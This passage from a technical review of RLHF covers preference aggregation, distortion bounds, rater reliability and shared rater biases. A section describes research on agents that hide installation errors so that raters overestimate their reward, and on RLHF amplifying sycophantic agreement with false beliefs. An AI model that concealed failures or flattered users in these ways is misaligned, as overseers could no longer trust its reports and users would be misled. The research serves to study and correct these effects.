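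Siththaranjan and colleagues took this point from voting theory, where it is well known that the Borda count sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the same is true of any voting rule without randomness that can elect any of three or more options, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

In a large dataset, a single rater has little influence and may not know how others will answer. The risk is greater when a few people supply most of the labels. About 20 raters supplied most of Bai and colleagues' early data, roughly 4% each, so six of them acting together could have passed the 20% threshold.

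### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far RLHF can fall short of the best average reward. They assumed that each person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards and a shared β. They also assumed unlimited comparisons, with no record of who made each one. A method's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the best achievable average.

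Under these assumptions, raters' errors are useful. In the example with X and Y, with the benefits divided by 10 to fit the range, the majority cares so little that at β = 1 it picks X only 52% of the time, while the minority picks Y 73% of the time. X then wins 47% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks Y first. At β = 10, X wins 58%, and if everyone chooses perfectly it wins 80%. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so the frequency of errors there reflects how much people care. Farther out the curve flattens, so very strong and moderate preferences produce similar choice frequencies.

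Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

D(β) is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope out to the largest possible gap. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets a reward of 1 from one special response and 0 from all others. Everyone else gets a tiny reward from every response except the special one. With the right group sizes, every pair of responses splits the raters 50–50, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special response, although its average reward is D(β) times that of any other.

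Without a KL penalty, RLHF always produces the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF's distortion is then at most D(β)², and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Choice of the better response at the largest gap | D(β), the lowest possible guarantee | D(β)², the upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
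| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the policy has to stay near a starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, which the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks a and b in the wrong order. The policy cannot move far enough from the starting model to produce c often, so it favors the worse of a and b. This construction needs comparisons that are very different from the starting model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons match that output.

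Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the bound D(β) with or without a KL limit. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in raters' comparisons. In particular, the policy at least ties with the one that has the best average reward. Straight-line bounds on the logistic curve turn that tie into

0 ≤ β × (L × average reward of the Nash policy − ℓ × average reward of the best policy)

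where L is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ is its average slope out to β. The ratio of the two averages is therefore at most L/ℓ, which is D(β).

These bounds are for the worst possible populations, and typical losses may be much smaller. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Choosing X over Y gives users 0.8 instead of 2, a ratio of 2.5. If both responses gave everyone an extra 10, the ratio would be 1.1, although everyone would choose as before.

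### What labels from the same rater reveal

Shirali and colleagues also aimed for the average reward, but asked what a developer must know about the raters to reach it. They proved that anonymous comparisons are not enough to rank responses by average reward under any continuous model of choice, including softmax. They then changed the DPO loss to use information about who gave each label.

Their first method needs only pairs of labels from the same person. Let Δ be the reward gap between two responses, which varies from rater to rater, and let m be its average. The share of raters who choose the first response is approximately

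σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × variance of Δ

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Standard DPO in effect ignores the second term. To estimate the variance, a separate model learns how often one person would give the same answer twice, which rises with differences in taste. It learns this from people's answers to different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favored a compromise that had a lower average reward, and the correction moved the policy toward the responses with the highest average.

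Their second method requires a label from every type of rater on every pair and trains only on the pairs where all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's odds of choosing Y over X are the exponential of the gap between their rewards for Y and X. The odds of all types choosing Y rather than all choosing X are the product of the individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the gaps. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the exact average gap.

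In the example with X and Y, the population can be treated as five equally common types, four that prefer X by a gap of 1 and one that prefers Y by a gap of 10. At β = 1, unanimous votes for Y are about 400 (e⁶) times as common as unanimous votes for X, which correctly implies an average gap of 1.2 in favor of Y. But the five types agree on only about one comparison in 190. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

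They tried the second method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, using Bai and colleagues' prompts and three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose by 4.3 percentage points for both the reward model and the policy. They redrew the labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the improvement required more labels. They suggest that developers who can identify the types fit a reward model for each one, average the scores and relabel the data, which would be more efficient.

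Two comparisons from each rater can in principle support other goals. Halpern and colleagues note that when each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one that is bitterly and evenly split. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the distribution of rater types. For instance, a developer could then maximize the product of people's rewards, which favors responses that benefit everyone somewhat over responses that divide them.

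### Does RLHF respect majorities?

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by whether it elects a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in majority votes. In the three-response example, A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count does not choose it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that learned rewards can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences even when raters compare every pair equally often. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank a response below one that every rater likes less, because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

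Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works so well if it fails these tests. They answered that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If one rater labels each pair of responses, every observed win rate is 0% or 100%. They proved that the reward model then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and reproduces the majority order whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking.

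However, each majority in this theorem consists of one person. If a different, randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and the three scores are equal. The theorem guarantees that the scores are consistent with the labels in the dataset, which may not reflect what most people prefer. A neural network also pools evidence from similar prompts, which brings back the averaging that the theorem avoids. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majority criteria "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labels.

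For datasets with several raters per pair, they recommend replacing the individual labels with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward model then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the three-response example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. The change turns an 80% vote for X into a unanimous one, which does not help the minority that gains 10 from Y.

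### Taste and reliability

A rater who often disagrees with the others may be careless, or may want something else. A natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each rater u a separate rationality coefficient:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(β_u × (r(A) − r(B)))

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model of this kind in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*. They prove that when raters differ in reliability, it estimates the shared scores more precisely from the same data than a model with one β for everyone. Their examples include couriers judging the difficulty of delivery routes, and they explicitly attribute the couriers' disagreements to expertise, not preference.

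*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) instead assumes that rater u follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_u and otherwise guesses. Setting q_u to 0.9 for every rater gives the 10% noise term that Christiano and colleagues used. Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters in several datasets and checked how often each method picked the same best item as a reference ranking. In a study of image-compression systems, modeling rater quality more than doubled this success rate among raters who had not passed a screening. Among screened raters it added only one percentage point, because they made few careless errors to correct.

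Both models assume that all raters share the same underlying scores, so they can account for a rater who consistently disagrees only as unreliable. Suppose the 80–20 split between X and Y recurs across many similar pairs. Either model would treat the minority as guessing and give their answers little weight. The answers that still counted would be nearly unanimous, so the fitted gap in favor of X would rise above ln 4. This correction helps when raters are careless, but it makes the reward less accurate for people with unusual needs.

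Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, assume that there is one correct order and that every rater is more likely to follow it than to reverse it on any pair. Reliability may otherwise vary in any way across raters and pairs, and the choices need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough raters and comparisons, the ranking that agrees with the most answers then approaches the correct one. The assumption separates the two cases, because the 40% who rank B above A violate it however carefully they answer, since they are more likely to choose B.

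A developer with enough answers from each rater could test the assumption. Someone who guesses will agree with the consensus about half the time, so a rater who agrees much less often must be applying a different standard or misreading the instructions. Aczel and colleagues found some unscreened raters below 50%. But the crowdsourced raters made fewer than 40 comparisons each, and someone guessing on 40 comparisons could easily get 42% by chance, since that is only one standard deviation below half.

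Newer datasets link labels to raters, which makes such tests possible. One of the datasets Aczel and colleagues used, HUMAINE (2025), has more than 100,000 comparisons of language models. Modeling rater quality on HUMAINE raised the rate of finding the best model from 97.4% to 98.5%. They scored this against a single public leaderboard, so the test cannot show whether the method treated differences in taste as carelessness. Halpern and colleagues cite PRISM (2024), a dataset of individualized feedback, as part of the evidence that people from different backgrounds and cultures disagree about how a model should behave.

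### What each remedy needs

Explicit voting rules require the least information about raters. Nash learning works with anonymous comparisons, and without a KL limit it follows the maximal lotteries rule, which always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes building a chosen voting rule into the training loss so that developers state openly how they resolve disagreement. Neither approach can measure how much a minority cares.

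A mixture of rewards uses several reward models, each representing part of the population. Developers can group raters by background or by patterns in their choices and fit one reward to each group. In 2025, Halpern and three colleagues proposed a version that needs no groups. It fits a small set of rewards so that, for each pair of responses, the share of rewards favoring each response matches the observed split among raters. This requires a good estimate of the split, which a single label per pair does not directly provide.

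Personalized rewards adapt to each user. No single user supplies enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so these methods learn a few shared components from everyone's data, then use a handful of each user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives each component.

In the example with X and Y, a policy given each user's type would yield an average benefit of 2.8. Always producing Y yields 2, and always producing X yields 0.8. A policy that draws at random from an 80–20 mixture of the two rewards gives X to 80% of users regardless of their type, and yields 1.04.

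Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, showed that coarse information about users can provide some of this gain. Their method learns one policy that responds to a user's group memberships, using a single comparison per person. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee D(β) relative to the best fixed policy for that group, even when the groups overlap. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is allowed to produce, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on simulated comparisons and evaluating on held-out ratings.

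The results in the table use different measures, so they show whether each remedy worked in its own test, not which one is best.

| Remedy | Data required | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by the 1st percentile (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Anonymous comparisons | Jailbroken response scored higher: 25.1% to 13.4% |
| Majority-vote labels (Xiao and colleagues) | Several raters per pair | A proof, with no measured gain |
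| Training on unanimous pairs (Shirali and colleagues) | A label from every type of rater on each pair | Agreement with average reward: 89.6% to 93.9% (reward model), 67.4% to 71.7% (policy) |
| Modeling rater quality (Aczel and colleagues) | Rater identity and many comparisons per rater | Best item found: 23.6% to 61.4% (unscreened raters), 98.9% to 99.9% (screened) |
| Group-conditioned policy (Brodkey and colleagues) | Group membership, in training and in use | Distortion for the worst-off group: 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.08 under the new method |

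Correcting for carelessness produced the largest gain, but only where carelessness was common. The tests involving differences in taste used simulated raters or simulated comparisons, so the benefit for real chatbot users is still uncertain.

Personalization is also not always desirable. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. In those cases the developer still has to decide how to combine the raters' conflicting answers, and a standard Bradley–Terry fit combines them by Borda count.

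## Raters who err in the same direction, 2022–2026

Even raters who all want the same thing can lead to a wrong reward model if they all make the same mistake. If they are all a little too impressed by long answers, for example, the Bradley–Terry model will fit their choices perfectly with a reward that overvalues length.

### How a shared bias enters the reward

Let each rater choose response A over response B with probability

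σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B))

where r is the reward by the raters' own standard and b measures how far extra length sways them. Collect the terms that belong to each response by writing r′(y) = r(y) + b × (length of y). The probability becomes

σ(r′(A) − r′(B))

This is a Bradley–Terry model with r′ in place of r, so maximum likelihood recovers r′ up to the usual constant for each prompt.

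If b is 0.5 per 100 words, and one response is worse than another by 0.4 but 100 words longer, raters choose as if the longer response were better by 0.1, so it wins 52.5% of comparisons instead of 40.1%. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the error, because the same raters produced the held-out labels. A reward model that had learned r would predict those labels less well than one that had learned r′.

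Training a policy on r′ amplifies the mistake. At λ = 0.05, the optimal policy raises the ratio of the longer response's probability to the better one's to about seven times its value under the starting model. Training on the true reward would instead reduce that ratio by a factor of about 3,000. Padding any answer also raises r′, as long as each extra 100 words lowers the quality by less than 0.5.

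In the linear case that Liu and colleagues describe, a logistic regression with length as a feature estimates a single coefficient for it. If longer answers are better by 0.2 per 100 words because they are more complete, and bias adds 0.5, the regression returns 0.7. It would return the same value for unbiased raters who value length at 0.7. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone cannot separate a reward from a bias.

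The same algebra covers any bias that depends only on the prompt and the response, such as a preference for a confident tone. Assigning sides at random largely removes a preference for whichever response appears on the left, because position is not a property of the response. If that preference adds 0.5 to the left-hand response's score, a true gap of 1 produces a fitted gap of 0.94 under random assignment.

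### Random flips and shared shifts

The table compares the errors of biased raters with those of unbiased raters whose labels flip at random 10% of the time. In every pair, the better response is 100 words shorter.

| True lead of the shorter response | Fitted lead, 10% of labels flipped | Fitted lead, length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.50 |

Random flips shrink the gaps, especially the large ones, but the better response still leads in every row. The length bias distorts the largest gap less than random flips do, but it puts the worse response ahead where the gap is smallest.

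In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this distinction to raters' states while they work, such as sustained stress. If each rater's state varies independently around a stable judgment, its effect averages out like any other noise. If some states are persistently more common and push choices the same way, averaging does not remove the effect, even when raters are independent of one another. Correlation between raters also reduces how much each new label adds. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two labels, 1,000 labels are as informative as about 90 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present rater state bias as a hypothesis and report no measurements of it. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from those who rank responses.

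Checking whether raters agree does not help detect a shared bias, because the bias makes them agree more. If two responses are equally good but one is 400 words longer, unbiased raters would agree with each other half the time, while raters with a length bias of b = 0.5 would agree 79% of the time. A developer who dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement might lose the least biased ones.

### Length and flattery

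It is hard to measure b from ordinary preference data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people gave longer responses higher scores, until the responses became repetitive. But the longer responses may have contained more of what people wanted.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, got around this by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then asked three people to choose between the two versions. They tested 100 queries for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. On average across the five, people were slightly less likely to choose a response the more of the feature it had, with a correlation of −0.12. People chose the flattering version about half the time. With 100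 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which rules out a strong preference for flattery but not a mild one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. This is compatible with the finding about flattery, because raters can easily notice and discount a gushing opening, but a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief has no reason to mark down a response that repeats it.

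### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave five language models, including Llama 2, hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex ones, and also collected answers without these instructions. Crowdworkers marked each answer for several kinds of error, and the three researchers then checked 300 of the answers more carefully. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

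| Tone of the answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the authors finding the most. The authors checked only about 60 answers per version, so their percentages are rough, and they knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the authors' rate for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

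Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check both answers for seven types of error. Nearly all of the workers were attentive. When one answer in a pair belonged to a different prompt, they rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in these misplaced answers, although being off topic does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their judgment of each error.

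Factual errors counted much less than refusals in overall quality scores, which were collected from separate groups of people. The scores also had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. This does not show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assured.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their rewritten pairs to four reward models. The models tended to score versions with more of each feature higher, with an average correlation of +0.36, against −0.12 for people. The models' rankings differed from the majority choice of raters more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, because people like lists too.

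Shared rater bias therefore can't explain everything that reward models get wrong. In a sample of the training data, when only one response in a pair used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Experts may use more jargon and also give better answers, in which case a reward model that scores jargon highly will fit the training labels fairly well. The mistake appears only when someone adds jargon without expertise. Unlike a shared bias, this error can be detected with the same raters if the developer tests the model on pairs that include such responses.

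Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major benchmark, RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, they used school math problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. The oldest model, based on the DeBERTa network, showed the traditional bias toward padded answers. Several newer models erred in the opposite direction, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length.

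All five models still scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged instead, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To test agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then had the user suggest an answer.

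| Reward model | Agreed with a user who was wrong | Agreed with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

So length bias has weakened or reversed in newer models, while the preferences for confidence and agreement persist. The tests do not show how much of these biases came from the raters.

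Even a small preference for agreement can change a policy a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the optimal policy agrees with false beliefs more often than the starting model if and only if agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/λ) among the starting model's responses. If agreeing responses score 0.2 higher than corrections and λ is 0.1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A starting model that agrees with a false belief 30% of the time then ends up agreeing 76% of the time. A model that is sure of its facts has some protection, since one that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches 7%.

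### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with sound judgment will still misjudge a response if important facts are out of sight. An AI agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands, and the rater may see only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater as Boltzmann-rational about what they believe happened. Let G be the true total reward of an episode and G_obs the average reward the rater expects after seeing the log. The rater prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

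σ(β(G_obs(1) − G_obs(2)))

If each episode always produces the same log, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G. The difference between them depends only on the episode, so the reward model learns it as part of the reward, as it did with the length bias.

In their smallest example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can try to install a second package called CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure subtracts slightly more, say 6, because the user would want to know about it. If only the driver appears in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or failed and hid the error. Suppose that the installation works half the time and that the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%.

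| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors unless a rater who sees the short log believes a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on long, detailed logs, which the user would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that no message means the agent did nothing, RLHF selects the agent that produces the unwanted logs to prove it did the work.

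Lang and colleagues proved that, in this setting, if RLHF rates one policy highest but another earns the most true reward, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. With deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the first policy's reward by more on average than the second's. With overjustification, the first policy gives up true reward and the rater underestimates its reward by less than the second's. This follows because the reward a rater expects equals the true reward, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. The first policy looks better to the rater but is worse, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller.

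The theorem does not require the agent to intend deception, and it assumes an unusually good rater, whose only weakness is missing information. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which training with raters who had limited time produced deceptive behavior. A rater who lacks the time or expertise to check a proof is in much the same position as one who cannot see it.

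If the developer knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each log, the reward model could account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples. Standard RLHF failed in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on, so even with a perfect model of the rater, the developer cannot learn from comparisons how the rater values each case separately.

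### Taking length out of the reward

Developers can try to correct length bias by subtracting the effect of length from the score, but they can't tell from the data how much of that effect is bias. In the example where the fitted coefficient is 0.7, they should subtract the 0.5 that is bias and leave the other 0.2. Subtracting all 0.7 penalizes complete answers, which may be why some newer reward models prefer short wrong ones.

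Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal activations. They took the average difference between activations for long and short correct answers as a "length direction", then removed each activation's component along that direction before computing the score. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on separate data fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the bias against hedged answers, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without losing something useful, such as agreement with users who were right.

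Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse. Their average rate of disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, a modest gain for a method that supplies the right answer directly.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy near their original levels. A likely explanation is that hedges add length, and the reward model already gave them lower scores.

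Tests of the reward model alone can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a real fix, a swap of one bias for another and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows each response's true reward. Which of the three occurs depends on the responses the trained policy produces, and a fixed test set may not contain them. They recommend training a policy or selecting responses with the corrected reward, then measuring confidence and agreement as well as length. They surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported all the evidence needed to show that a bias was gone.

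Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement, set at the smallest size that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The model may still keep whatever tendency to agree it had when training began.

### Assuming a flip rate

Another family of remedies changes the loss to allow for wrong labels. If a share ε of labels flips at random, the probability that the recorded label favors A is

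(1 − ε) σ(g) + ε (1 − σ(g))

where g is the true reward gap. A developer can maximize the likelihood of this formula instead of the plain one. Christiano and colleagues' 10% noise term is the case ε = 5%. An alternative keeps the plain loss ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) but replaces it, for each label, with

[(1 − ε) ℓ(g) − ε ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on the correct labels when averaged over the random flips. In principle, either version undoes the compression shown in the table of flipped labels, turning a fitted gap of 0.32 back into 0.4.

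Both losses make a shared bias worse. In the length example, the worse response wins 52.5% of the time. A loss that assumes 10% of labels are flipped corrects this to 53.1%, which raises the response's undeserved lead from 0.10 to 0.125. Random flips alone would turn the correct 40.1% into 52.5% only if 63% of the labels flipped, but these losses require a flip rate below half because they assume that most labels for any given pair are right.

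### Better-informed raters

Better raters address the cause more directly. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid raters. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive comparisons, in which the rater sees everything, with many cheap ones, and letting raters question the agent about what it did.

A developer can also use a small number of careful labels to measure a bias that can't be measured from ordinary labels, even in large numbers. If the developer adds 100 useless words to each of 400 responses and asks raters to choose between the padded and original versions, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.1, which is precise enough to detect a bias of 0.5. This method relies on the developer's judgment that the added words are useless, and it requires a new test for every bias, including any that nobody has identified yet.

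Experts can be biased too. Anchoring bias, for example, can lead physicians to keep a first diagnosis of asthma when later signs point to heart failure. Experts who share a bias with everyone else will not reveal it, and their agreement may make the labels look more trustworthy than they are.

### A separate β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the biased labels but give them less influence. Where some earlier methods estimate a β for each rater, theirs sets one for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

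β = σ(k(θ − D))

and the loss for that label is −log σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))). The threshold θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a label, and k sets how abruptly that happens. On their larger dataset they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, which is close to a switch. A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question offered a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the raters by labeling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model.

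| Training | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% | about 41% |
| β = 1 for every label | 1.8% | about 10% |
| β set for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Other fixed values of β, and values chosen at random, did no better than β = 1. Changing a fixed β only rescales the fitted rewards, so the biased answer, which has three of every four labels, still scores higher. When each label has its own β, the correct answer scores higher if its label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. With the values of 0.95 and 0.05 above, the correct answer leads by about 2.6.

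The new β is better understood as a measure of how far to trust a label than as a rationality coefficient. In the Boltzmann model, β describes the rater facing a pair, before the choice. The new β depends on which answer the rater chose, so the probabilities of the two choices for a given pair no longer add up to 1. Horter and colleagues also tried judging only whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, which would give both choices the same β. On BRU that version scored 9.4%, no better than a fixed β.

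The results are strong for CogBias and weak for BRU. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored about the same on BRU, where the test set had only 21 questions and the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant. On CogBias, performance depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the difference was at most one point.

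In a further test, the simulated raters preferred the correct and biased answers equally often. Their labels carried no information about which answer was right, yet the trained model answered 82.7% of questions correctly, against 47.9% with a fixed β. All of that gain came from the judge. The method therefore needs an independent standard for what raters would want without the bias. The answer keys gave Horter and colleagues such a standard, and they also used the keys to choose k and θ. On CogBias, they used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were backward.

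They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That is a good defense for the gambler's fallacy, where probability theory supplies the right answer. It is weaker for length, tone and agreement, where the judge may be more biased than the raters. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language models used as judges preferred the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Such a judge could discount the labels of raters who resisted flattery. And when someone asks for comments on a poem, there is no correct answer to show whether a rater who chose the kinder reply was biased or simply preferred kindness.

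## Preferences that no single score can express, 2020–2026

A shared bias fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so it can't be detected from the data. Other patterns of choice can't fit the model, because it gives each response a single score. People tend to treat near-duplicates as one option, which violates IIA, and a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some researchers have built models that allow such patterns. Others reply that a reward model can describe people inaccurately and still be useful, as long as it ranks responses correctly.

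### Near-duplicate paths

The red bus and blue bus problem is worse for demonstrations than for commuters, because a person who guides a robot arm chooses from a continuum of paths, most of which have many close neighbors. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, changed the softmax rule to allow for this. Their model, LESS, divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighborhood is:

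P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here R(ξ) is the reward of path ξ, and s measures how similar the features of two paths are. The sum runs over all available paths, including ξ itself. Three identical paths each keep a third of their weight, so together they count as one option.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model by asking people online to pick a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same map with two more routes on the right, as short as the first. The softmax rule predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, and LESS predicts no change. The actual share was 41%. Only 37 people saw this version, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, but the result is still precise enough to reject the softmax prediction.

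Ignoring similarity also distorts what a robot infers from demonstrations. Suppose there is one path on the left and three near-identical paths on the right, and the robot must infer which side a person prefers, given that the difference in reward is 1. If each side counted as one option, a demonstration on either side would multiply the odds that the person prefers that side by 2.7. Under the softmax rule, which counts each path separately, a left-hand demonstration multiplies those odds by 4.4 and a right-hand one by only 1.7. The robot therefore infers too much from a demonstration when the path has few similar alternatives and too little when it has many.

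Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. A computer cannot list every path the arm could take, so it must use a sample. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, when samples were small, inferences from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the softmax rule. When the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the softmax rule was more consistent. Neither finding shows which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. LESS also needs a designer to choose the features that define similarity, which would be much harder for essays than for paths.

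### When paraphrases split the vote

Text has even more near-duplicates than motion does, because there are many ways to say the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that near-duplicates can lead RLHF to favor one response over another that most people prefer.

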